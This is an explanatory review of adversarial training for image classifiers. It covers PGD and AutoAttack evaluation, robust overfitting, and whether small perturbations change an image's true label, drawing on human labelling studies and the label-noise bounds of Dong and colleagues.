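# Label noise in adversarial training and the effect of filtering low-confidence examples

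## How does adversarial training work, and how is its success measured?

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to give correct answers on inputs that an attacker has deliberately altered. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the attacker changes colour values so slightly that a person hardly notices. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how training data affect robustness, gives the example of a stop sign that a classifier mistakes for a speed sign after a slight perturbation. Ordinary training does not protect against such attacks. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, a network with ordinary training correctly labels 94.78% of unaltered test images, but 0.0% of them once an attack has altered them.

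Adversarial training defends a network against altered images by including them in training. An algorithm perturbs each training image to mislead the current network, and the network then learns to give the perturbed image the original image's label.

### The training objective

A classifier for ten classes computes ten scores for an image and converts them into ten probabilities that add up to one. The probability that it gives to a class is its confidence in that class. Where no class is named, confidence means the probability of the assigned label, that is, the label attached to the image in the training set. The usual measure of error in training, the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of this one probability:

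ℓ(f(x; θ), y) = −log p(y | x; θ)

Here x is the image, y its assigned label, f the network and θ its weights. A confidence of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a confidence of 0.5 a loss of 0.69, and a confidence of 0.1 a loss of 2.30. Low-confidence examples therefore contribute a disproportionately large share of the total loss.

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss over the training images small. The standard adversarial version comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who put a second optimisation problem inside the first:

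min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) ]

The inner part searches for the perturbation δ that most increases the loss on a given image. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the loss is small even under this perturbation. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no colour value may change by more than ε, the perturbation radius. On a scale from 0 to 255, the usual radius of 8/255 allows every colour value in the image to shift at once by up to eight units in either direction, about 3% of the range.

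### One training step

Finding the exact inner maximum is impractical for a network of any useful size, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack. The usual settings on the small-image benchmarks are ε = 8/255, a step size α of 2/255 and ten steps, though Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps.

1. **Start.** PGD adds a random perturbation within the permitted range to the image.
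2. **Gradient sign step.** The algorithm computes how the loss on the assigned label would respond to a small change in each colour value. It then moves every value by α in whichever direction raises the loss, ignoring how steep the slope is.
3. **Projection.** Where a value has moved more than ε from the original, the algorithm sets it back to the limit. Steps 2 and 3 repeat ten times. In symbols, each round is δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y)), −ε, ε).
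4. **Weight update.** The network receives the finished image x + δ together with the old label y, and the optimiser changes the weights so as to lower the loss on that pair.

For example, a colour value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 123 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it goes to 125, then 127, then 129, and the projection returns it to 128. Ten steps of two units can cross the whole permitted interval, so the starting point does not limit the search. In the next epoch (one pass through the training set), PGD starts afresh on the same image, against a network that has since changed.

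The attack perturbs the image to move the network's prediction away from the label y, and the network is then trained to predict y for the perturbed image. The procedure never checks whether y still describes that image.

Mądry and colleagues tested PGD on the inner problem by restarting it from 100,000 random points around single images. The final losses lay close together, without extreme outliers, which is decent evidence, though not proof, that an attacker who relies on gradients will not find a perturbation with a much higher loss. For the outer problem, Danskin's theorem justifies computing the weight update at the worst-case image. Its conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, but the adversarial loss does fall steadily in training, which supports the practice. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer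 and colleagues, 2024), a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computing time as an ordinary one.

A widely used variant is TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019. Its loss adds the cross-entropy on the clean image to a penalty on the difference between the network's output probabilities for the clean image and for its perturbed copy. The penalty has an adjustable weight, β, and a larger β gives robustness more weight relative to accuracy on clean images. Only the cross-entropy term uses the assigned label.

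### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and weak attacks

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack at a stated radius. (Many papers report robust error instead, which is 100% minus robust accuracy.)

The definition of robust accuracy has to specify the attack, because accuracy under any particular attack is only an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy. If an attack fails on an image, either no harmful perturbation exists within the radius or the attack did not find it, and both cases count as a success for the model. Mądry and colleagues tested one network, with 87.3% clean accuracy, against several attacks. It scored 56.1% against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against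 twenty steps, about ten points lower than against FGSM.

For this reason most recent papers also report AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. Two are refined versions of PGD with different loss functions (APGD-CE and APGD-DLR), a third (FAB) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, and the fourth (Square Attack) uses no gradients. Square Attack matters because some defences make PGD fail by making the gradient uninformative, without making the model more robust. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

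The gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack depends on the model. Bartoldson and colleagues report that accuracy in their own PGD evaluation is only about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained with a fast, single-step form of adversarial training scores 51.31% under fifty steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. A gain of two or three points measured only with PGD is therefore hard to interpret, and many of the gains that papers claim for treating uncertain examples differently are about that size.

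Accuracy under AutoAttack is also an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an adaptive attack, which an evaluator designs against one particular defence, can lower it further. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes an operation that a developer adds to a network after training. With it, the strongest CIFAR-10 model reached 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack reduced this to 73.10%. In *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, its maintainers wrote that they welcome adaptive attacks.

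### The benchmarks and the current record

Three datasets of small colour images recur in this literature. CIFAR-10 has ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images but a hundred classes, so each class has only 500 training images. Tiny-ImageNet has two hundred classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. RobustBench ranks models under uniform conditions on the two CIFAR datasets but not on Tiny-ImageNet. Results on Tiny-ImageNet come from individual papers that use their own networks and attack settings, so comparisons between papers are weaker.

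In April 2026, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 8/255, was 73.71%. The model that achieved it is the largest that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024, and its clean accuracy is 93.68%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) ranks the *MeanSparse* model first at 75.28%, but that figure predates the adaptive attack. The CIFAR-100 record is much lower, at 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% clean accuracy, according to RobustBench.

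These records are a poor benchmark for methods that deal with label noise, because much of their accuracy comes from scale. The CIFAR-10 record holder was trained on 300 million synthetic images. The best RobustBench entry that lists neither additional nor synthetic images reaches 58.09%. Plain PGD training of a PreActResNet-18, a small network that many of the experiments use, gives 46.95% on CIFAR-10 and 23.78% on CIFAR-100 in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025). Doubling the radius to 16/255 lowers the CIFAR-10 figure to 22.29%.

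Making a model robust also lowers its clean accuracy, a loss that papers seldom state. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinarily trained networks of identical architecture and found an average loss of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, though the second average covers only ten models. Any remedy therefore needs to be judged on both clean and robust accuracy, because it is easy to improve one while lowering the other.

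### Robust overfitting and early stopping

In ordinary deep learning, practitioners commonly train for as long as the budget allows, because test accuracy usually keeps improving or at least does not suffer. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that adversarial training behaves differently. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten after epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on the test set peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, while the robust loss on the training images continued to fall. They named this robust overfitting.

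Clean accuracy rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so monitoring it would not have revealed the problem. The effect occurred on more than one dataset. The table shows robust accuracy, calculated from the error rates that Rice and colleagues measured with PGD. "Best" is the checkpoint (the saved state of the network) with the highest robust test accuracy during training, and "last" is the average over the final five epochs.

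| Dataset | Radius | Best | Last | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The decline persisted with smoother learning-rate schedules and larger networks, and it also occurred with TRADES. Robust overfitting differs from "catastrophic overfitting", a failure of single-step training in which the network learns to withstand only the weak attack used in training. Catastrophic overfitting can be detected by running a stronger attack on the training images, whereas robust overfitting appears only on test images, under the same attack used in training.

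The simplest countermeasure is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy. Choosing that checkpoint on the test set would inflate the reported accuracy, so Rice and colleagues chose it using 1,000 held-out training images. For a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy, against 53.3% for the checkpoint that was best on the test set. None of the standard regularisation and augmentation methods they tried beat early stopping when used alone. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched the published result of TRADES, which erased most of the field's apparent progress up to that point.

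A new method compared only with the last checkpoint of plain adversarial training can show a gain of eight points on CIFAR-10 that early stopping alone would have achieved. The fair comparison is with the best checkpoint. A small gap between the best and last checkpoints is an advantage only if the best checkpoint's robust accuracy has not dropped.

### Ordinary label noise

Researchers knew long before adversarial training that wrong labels can also make a model worse as it fits its training data more closely. Suppose an annotator labels a blurred picture of a deer in tall grass as "horse". A network that trains long enough will memorize this error and may then misjudge other deer. If 500 of 50,000 training images are mislabelled, the label noise is 1%. Xiong and colleagues count mislabelled samples among the properties of a dataset that affect robust accuracy.

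Some images don't have a single right label, so the more careful definitions use a true label distribution, which gives the probability that each class is the right one for the image. A sharp photograph has nearly all of the probability on one class, while a blurred one might have 70% on cat and 30% on dog.

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that adversarial training produces label noise even when the annotators made no mistakes, because the perturbation changes what the image shows while the label stays the same. This is plausible, since Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from a small study with human participants that about one in ten attacked test images no longer fits its label. If the argument holds for training images too, label noise might explain robust overfitting, and the examples in which the network has least confidence would be the obvious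 ones to remove. But the network would probably also have low confidence in correctly labelled images that are difficult, and it may need those images to become robust. The questions are which explanation of low confidence fits the evidence better, and whether removing such examples works better than reweighting them, perturbing them less or correcting their labels.

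## Does a small perturbation change which label is right?

The argument that adversarial training creates its own label noise contains two claims that need separate evidence. The stronger claim is that a perturbation can cause a label change, where a different class now describes the image best. For example, a picture of a horse becomes a picture of a dog, so the label inherited from the original image is wrong. The weaker claim is that a perturbation can cause a probability shift, where the original class remains the most probable but becomes less probable because the perturbation blurs the object or adds some features of another class. The inherited label is then still the best single answer, but training treats it as more certain than it is.

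Much research on robustness assumes that a small perturbation changes neither an image's true label nor the probability of each label. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), for example, argues that human vision proves a classifier can be both accurate and robust, since small perturbations do not affect human perception. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines a perturbation as adversarial only if the image keeps its true label, a condition that PGD does not enforce. The definition also gives every image exactly one true label, so it cannot represent a shift in label probabilities.

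Testing whether the assumption holds at a radius of 8/255 requires people to label the perturbed photographs, because the true label of a photograph is, by convention, what people see in it.

### How a probability shift becomes label noise

Dong and colleagues use the total variation distance to express how far a perturbation moves the true label distribution. For two distributions P and Q over the classes, this is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of classes J. It equals half the sum of the differences over the single classes k:

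TV(P, Q) = max over J of |P(J) − Q(J)| = ½ Σₖ |P(k) − Q(k)|

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no class in common.

Suppose an image shows a cat with probability 0.95 and a dog with probability 0.05, and an attack changes these probabilities to 0.80 and 0.20. Each probability changes by 0.15, so the distance is ½ (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15. "Cat" is still the most probable class by a wide margin, so the attack shifts the probabilities without changing the label.

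The distance is a lower bound on label noise because the old and new labels can differ on more images than the change in probabilities requires. If the annotators' labels for 1,000 such images follow the original probabilities, 950 images are labelled "cat" and 50 "dog". After the attack, labels that follow the new probabilities would be "cat" for 800 images and "dog" for 200, so at least 150 images labelled "cat" should now be labelled "dog". If the old and new labels are independent, 190 images labelled "cat" should be "dog" and 40 labelled "dog" should be "cat", which makes 230 labels wrong.

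The same reasoning works for any two distributions. Suppose the assigned label falls within some set of classes more often than the true label does. The excess can only come from images whose assigned label lies inside the set and whose true label lies outside it, and on all of those images the labels differ. Dong and colleagues turn this into a bound for a training set of N images, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

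label noise ≥ average TV(assigned, true) − √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

The last term allows for chance in a finite sample. With 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, it is only about 0.6 percentage points. Dong and colleagues also assume that annotators make no mistakes on clean images, which is not quite realistic but isolates the noise that the perturbation adds. The assigned labels still follow the distribution of the clean images, so any distance between the clean and perturbed distributions counts as new noise. That distance depends on the perturbation radius, among other things.

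The paper's example is deliberately simple: all images in a small training set are identical, and their true label is certain. An attack then moves a probability of η from the correct class to the other K − 1 classes, divided evenly among them. The total variation distance between the label distributions before and after the attack is exactly η, so with η = 0.1 at least about 10% of the labels are noisy. With ten classes, each wrong class has a probability of only 1.1%, and the original class is still 81 times as probable as any other. Ten per cent would be a lot of noise for a carefully annotated dataset, but no one looking at a single image from this set would call its label wrong.

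That is also a reason for caution in comparing this noise with ordinary label noise. In a dataset with 10% ordinary noise, some images have labels that contradict those of similar images, and a network has to memorise these exceptions to fit them. In the example of Dong and colleagues, the images are identical and all have the same label, so there is nothing to memorise. The network learns to predict the original class with a probability of 1.0 where 0.9 would be right. If annotators relabelled the perturbed images at random according to the true distribution, the labels would contradict each other, but the cross-entropy loss would be lowest at the correct 0.9. Inherited labels therefore mainly cause overconfidence. Dong and colleagues extend the reasoning to real datasets by treating images with similar features as identical, which is plausible but leaves open how closely the effects of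 the two kinds of noise resemble each other.

### What people see in attacked CIFAR-10 images

Bartoldson and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on natural images at the usual radius. They estimate that one attacked test image in ten no longer fits its label. They started with the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that their strongest model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team classified the attacked versions in a web application, in batches of 100, and marked their confidence in each answer as low or high. They then did the same for the clean versions. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, also classified the attacked versions.

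The three people gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked images on average, and GPT-4 gave it to 44%. Each person did at least 21% worse on the attacked images than on the clean ones.

Some correct answers were lucky guesses and some wrong ones were slips, so Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. The invalid images make up 28% of the successful attacks and 7.3% of the whole test set.

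The invalid images fall into two groups that correspond roughly to the two claims. For 39% of them, or about 280 images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the attacked model. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive. Examples include a cat that looks like a bird and a horse that looks like a dog. The attack had added features of the new animal that are not in the clean picture, so these are label changes. They make up just under 3% of the test set. The remaining images are ambiguous because the object is so distorted that people cannot tell what it is. In these images the probability is spread over several classes, and in some cases the original class may no longer be the most probable.

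These counts do not include smaller probability shifts. If a perturbation lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.95 to 0.80, nearly everyone will still answer "cat", and the image counts as valid. The 7.3% therefore covers only severe cases, and label noise in the sense of Dong and colleagues could be considerably higher.

The estimate of one in ten comes from a different calculation. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that their model classified correctly under attack, and added the average number of correct human answers on the other 2,629. This gives a human accuracy of 90.46%, or an error of about 9.5%. Some of that error is unrelated to the attack. Average human accuracy on the 2,629 attacked images was 25% lower than on the clean versions, which puts accuracy on the clean versions at 85% to 89%, depending on whether the 25% is a relative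 figure or a difference in percentage points. People would therefore have misclassified more than one in ten of these images without a perturbation, which accounts for three or four of the 9.5 points. A better estimate of the error caused by the attack itself is about 6% of the test set.

Bartoldson and colleagues draw further support from extrapolating how robust accuracy grows with model size, data and computing power. Their curves level off near 90%, close to the human figure. The match is encouraging, but the extrapolation goes far beyond any existing model, and the human figure is an average over three people.

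The sample has other weaknesses. The participants belonged to the team that ran the study, knew CIFAR-10 well and could tell which images had been attacked. They saw only images that had fooled one model. Outsiders given the same written instructions might disagree more. The researchers have put some of the images into a public quiz to collect more answers.

For label noise, the main limitation is that these are test images, whereas adversarial training uses training images and a weaker attack. Bartoldson and colleagues show only one example of an image perturbed with ten steps of PGD, a horse that could afterwards pass for either a horse or a dog. This proves that the effect exists but not that it is common. They also cite earlier experiments with high-resolution images, in which attacks on robust networks misled people more often than attacks on ordinary networks. If this also holds for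 small images, adversarial training should produce few invalid images in the first epochs and more as the network becomes more robust.

### Digits that change within the permitted range

Test attacks of this kind try to mislead a network, and any effect on people is a by-product. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) searched directly for changes to an image that alter its correct label. They used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For each test digit, their algorithm searched the training images of other digits, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size, and picked a convincing target. It then altered the test digit to bring it as close to this target as a fixed limit allowed.

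One limit was an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues used this radius to train their MNIST network, and it is nearly ten times 8/255. In a separate experiment, the algorithm could change each pixel by any amount but had to change as few pixels as possible (the ℓ0 norm). It changed a median of 25 of the 784 pixels. Forty people classified the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones.

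*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), by the same five researchers, added a radius of 0.4. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand in an image editor. The table gives the share of digits that people read as a different digit after the changes.

| Limit on the perturbation | Method | Share with a new label |
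|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | – | 0% |
| Few pixels (median 25), any amount | Algorithm | 55% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3 | Algorithm | 21% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4 | Algorithm | 37% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

The published counts are not fully consistent. In their text, Jacobsen and colleagues count a digit as changed only if 70% of the evaluators agreed on the new digit. By that standard, 48 of 100 digits changed in the few-pixels experiment and 14 of 100 at radius 0.3. The higher figures in the table probably include every digit for which the evaluators' most common answer was new. On either count, a sizeable minority of digits changed at a radius where researchers had routinely trained networks to keep the old label.

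Adversarial training made the networks ignore even some changes that altered how people read a digit. On the digits that people read differently at radius 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label in 33% of cases and the adversarially trained network in none, although there were only about twenty such digits. Tramèr and colleagues then trained a series of networks with radii from 0 to 0.4 and found that networks trained with a larger radius agreed with people less often on the altered digits.

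One network comes with a proof that it classifies at least 87% of the test digits correctly under any perturbation of up to 0.4. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the original label stays correct after the perturbation. On 100 digits that the algorithm had altered within this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

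These experiments show that a ball around an image, meaning all the images within the permitted radius, can contain images of another class, and that training with inherited labels then teaches a network to overlook real differences. They do not show how often PGD reaches such images. The algorithm in the experiments targeted a particular other digit, whereas PGD only searches for a higher loss, and the direction of a perturbation strongly affects whether the class changes. Tramèr and colleagues mention an experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in which a patterned perturbation of 16/255 made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, though random noise of the same size does not change what the image shows.

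Perturbations of 25/255 have reliably misled human labellers on CIFAR-10, and in other work 32/255 was enough to turn images of one class gradually into images of a different class. These perturbations are about three and four times the usual radius. At least two projects have tried to train robust networks at 32/255, and such training probably teaches the networks some wrong labels.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports label changes on CIFAR-100 at a perturbation size of 8/255. Fort attacked his own defence, which combines predictions from many layers of a network, and showed two of the images that fooled it to a lecture audience with a short list of classes. Most of the audience took the house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the model had. This evidence is anecdotal because it rests on two images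 that Fort chose and showed with a limited set of answers, but it is consistent with the deceptive images that Bartoldson and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

### Why the distance between classes does not settle the matter

The main evidence against small perturbations changing the right label is the distance between images with different labels. If pictures of cats and dogs lie far apart, a small perturbation cannot turn one into the other. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the distance from every training image to the nearest training image with a different label in four datasets. It used the ℓ∞ norm on a colour scale from 0 to 1, where 8/255 is about 0.031.

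| Dataset | Attack radius | Smallest distance between classes | Ratio of distance to twice the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 |

The distance between two images from different classes should be compared with twice the perturbation radius, because both images could move towards each other. In CIFAR-10, the closest such pair differs by 54 units out of 255 in some colour value, while two perturbations together can change a colour value by at most 16. The distances from test images to training images of another class are slightly larger. Yang and colleagues had to exclude three out of 73,257 examples, including an image that occurs in SVHN with more than one label.

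They use this separation to prove that a perfectly robust and accurate classifier exists. The classifier assigns every image to the class with the closest member. If all classes are at least 2r apart and an image moves by at most r, it is still within r of its own class and at least r away from every other. No other class is closer, so the label need not change. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy in robust training comes from the training methods and not from the data.

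Perturbations of 8/255 cannot bring two differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images to the same point, so the labels that perturbed images inherit never directly contradict each other. A sufficiently flexible network can therefore fit all of them.

But the proof by Yang and colleagues defines the correct label for a perturbed image as the label of the original. It shows that a classifier can keep that label everywhere within the radius, but doesn't address whether people would want it to. They also assume that every image belongs to exactly one class, so probability shifts cannot occur in their framework.

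On MNIST, a perturbation can be small relative to the distance between classes and still change which digit people see. The classes are at least 0.737 apart, which is more than twice 0.3, so a radius of 0.3 is safe by the criterion of Yang and colleagues. Yet at this radius people saw a different digit in 14 to 21 out of 100 altered images. The criterion misses these cases because it uses only distances between images in the dataset, which doesn't include the altered digits, with strokes partly erased or drawn in grey. Those distances don't show whether the space between the images contains recognisable digits, or where people would draw the line between a 3 and a 5.

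The ℓ∞ distances are less reassuring than they look, because the distance between two images is only the largest difference among their colour values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these values, and two unrelated photographs will nearly always differ strongly in at least one, so two images can be far apart and still look much alike. An attack, however, can shift all 3,072 values at once, each in the direction that does most damage. A perturbation of 8/255 covers about 15% of the straight line between the two closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes. Moving that far along the line would seldom change the label but could well make the picture more ambiguous.

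Yang and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that they measured samples and not the underlying distributions, and that images of dogs that look like cats may exist even if the datasets contain hardly any. This caveat matters for adversarial training because it generates images that are not in the dataset.

### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies with human participants have mostly addressed related questions. In the largest, reported in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether images had been adversarially perturbed, at radii from 1/255 to 8/255. Noticing a perturbation doesn't mean that the right label has changed, since a person may see the noise in a picture and still be sure it shows a cat.

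Other experiments use perturbations beyond the usual radius. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified photographs overlaid with geometric patterns. Their accuracy stayed above 93% at every level of difficulty, though the task was easy, with ten clearly distinct classes. An easily visible pattern can therefore leave the label unchanged. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies the opposite case, in which the attacked model keeps its correct prediction despite large, clearly visible perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the model stayed at 100% accuracy, while a separate recognition model used as a stand-in for human viewers fell to about 49%. A pilot with five people was consistent with this. Adversarial training did not make networks less susceptible, which fits the finding on MNIST that robust networks are insensitive to changes that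 matter to people.

A probability shift is harder to measure than a label change because it requires many answers to the same image. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generated images on the boundary between two classes according to neural networks, such as frog and turtle, and recorded the entropy of people's answers, which measures how evenly the answers spread over the classes. Higher entropy was associated with longer response times, so both probably reflect real uncertainty. Using the same method on CIFAR-10 training images after ten steps of PGD would give the label distributions that the theory of Dong and colleagues requires.

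Without such data, researchers use a network's predictions in place of human judgments. Dong and colleagues argue that the probabilities an adversarially trained classifier assigns are close to the true label distribution. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. Ten people then chose between the two classes for each picture. The classifiers matched an individual participant's answer in 48.6% to 51.3% of cases, no better than chance, while the majority answer of the other participants matched it in about 86%.

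The two classifiers could only average 50%, because on every picture one had to be right and the other wrong. The results from 17 other robust models, which played no part in generating the pictures, are more informative. These models agreed with people in 67.3% of cases, while participants agreed with one another in 81.3%. However, the pictures were selected for disagreement between robust models, and none is a photograph with a small perturbation, so the study does not show that robust networks misjudge ordinary PGD examples. It does show that they can be confident where people see something else, and any estimate of label noise that relies on their probabilities inherits this error.

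### What invalid test images do to robust accuracy

When an attack turns an image of a horse into an image of a dog, a model must still answer "horse" to pass the test. Such invalid images lower the attainable score below 100% and reward models for ignoring changes that people would notice.

Bartoldson and colleagues recalculated their best model's score without the 727 invalid images. Its robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy rose from 90.46% to 96.46%. The model is still about 17 points below the human estimate. Of its 2,629 original errors, 1,902 are genuine by this standard, so changed labels account for only a little more than a quarter.

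The corrected score is slightly too high because the participants looked only at images that the model got wrong. If a perturbation changed an image's class but the model still predicted the old label, the image counts as a success. Other researchers also cannot reuse the list of 727 images as it stands, because AutoAttack computes a new perturbation for each model, and an image that becomes invalid in an attack on one model may stay clear in an attack on another. If attacks on robust networks are more likely to mislead people, attacks on less robust models probably produce fewer invalid images.

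This matters for comparisons between training methods, which often differ by only two or three points. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set. A method that gains two points under AutoAttack could be recognizing valid images better, or it could be predicting the original label more often on images that no longer fit it, and we can't tell which from the score alone. A method that removes or relabels ambiguous training images could even lose points because its model learned to respond to a real change. Finding out would require showing people the attacked images on which the two models differ, which may number only a few hundred for a two-point gain on CIFAR-10.

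## How do perturbation radius and confidence set the amount of label noise?

Dong and colleagues also relate label noise to the perturbation radius and to confidence. Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the noise in a training set of N perturbed images. With probability 1 − δ,

label noise ≥ (ε/2)(1 − q) σ_m/L − (ε²/4) σ_M − √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

Here ε is the perturbation radius and q is the data quality, the average true probability of the assigned label over the clean training set. The other constants describe how p(x), the true probability of the assigned label, changes as the image x changes. A change of size d in the image changes p by at most L · d. The constants σ_m and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvatures of p near the image, meaning the rates at which its slope changes. They are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The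 square root is the same allowance for chance as in the bound based on total variation distance.

Data quality q appears in the formula as 1 − q, so lower confidence in the assigned labels means more noise. Dong and colleagues describe the noise as "proportional to" both the radius and the data quality, but taken literally, that wording reverses the relationship between noise and data quality.

### Deriving the bound

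The proof imagines an attacker who knows the true probability p and takes one step of length ε in the direction in which p falls fastest:

x′ = x − ε ∇p(x) / ‖∇p(x)‖

The gradient ∇p(x) points in the direction of steepest increase in p, and its length ‖∇p(x)‖ is the slope in that direction. Distances here are Euclidean (the ℓ2 norm).

The total variation distance between the label distributions of x and x′ is at least half the change in p, because the assigned class contributes one term to the sum that defines the distance. This bound is looser than necessary, because the other classes gain whatever probability the assigned class loses. The distance is therefore at least the whole change in p, and the theorem would still hold if its first two terms were doubled.

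How far p falls over the step depends on the slope at x and on how much the slope flattens along the way:

p(x) − p(x′) ≥ ε ‖∇p(x)‖ − (ε²/2) σ_M

The first term is the fall at a constant slope. The second allows for the largest possible flattening.

It remains to connect the slope with confidence. Let x* be the nearest image whose label is certain, so that p(x*) = 1. No probability can exceed 1, so x* is a maximum and the slope there is zero. Because p changes by at most L per unit of distance, x must be at least (1 − p(x))/L away from x*. If the slope changes at a rate of at least σ_m over that distance, then

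‖∇p(x)‖ ≥ σ_m (1 − p(x)) / L

When an image's label is less certain, the label's probability is further from its peak and changes faster, so a perturbation of a given size lowers it more. Combining the three inequalities and averaging over the training set replaces 1 − p(x) with 1 − q, and adding the sampling allowance completes the theorem.

### Worked numbers

If q = 0.8, σ_m = 1, σ_M = 2 and L = 1, values chosen only for easy arithmetic, the first two terms of the bound become 0.1ε − 0.5ε².

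| Radius ε (ℓ2) | First term | Second term | Bound before the sampling allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0050 | 0.0013 | 0.0038 |
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 0.15 | 0.0150 | 0.0113 | 0.0038 |
| 0.20 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.0250 | 0.0313 | −0.0063 |

The bound peaks at 0.5% of the labels and returns to zero at a radius of 0.2. The sampling allowance for 50,000 images is about 0.6%, which exceeds the peak, so the theorem does not guarantee any label noise at any radius. The proof permits doubling the first two terms, which raises the peak to 1% and leaves a guarantee of about 0.4% label noise after subtracting the allowance.

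Lower data quality raises the bound's peak, which grows with the square of 1 − q. Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.6 quadruples the peak, from 0.005 to 0.02, and moves it from a radius of 0.1 to 0.2.

The claim that noise is proportional to the radius therefore holds only for small radii, and only for the lower bound. The bound declines beyond ε = 0.1 because its σ_M term assumes the largest possible flattening over the whole step. This decline does not mean that real noise falls. A larger radius permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the worst perturbation of p cannot get smaller.

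### Gaps in the proof

The assumption about curvature conflicts with the rest of the argument. Dong and colleagues require σ_m to be positive, so p must curve upwards in every direction. But x* is a maximum, where p can only be flat or curve downwards. If p curved upwards at a rate of at least 1 all the way from x*, the probability of the assigned label would be at least 1.02 at a distance of 0.2, which is impossible.

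We can repair the argument for clear pictures by assuming that p curves downwards at a rate of at least σ_m throughout a region containing x*, x and x′. The slope inequality still holds, and the curvature now makes the step more damaging instead of less, so the second term changes sign and the bound improves. The assumption can't hold everywhere, because p has to level off before it reaches zero.

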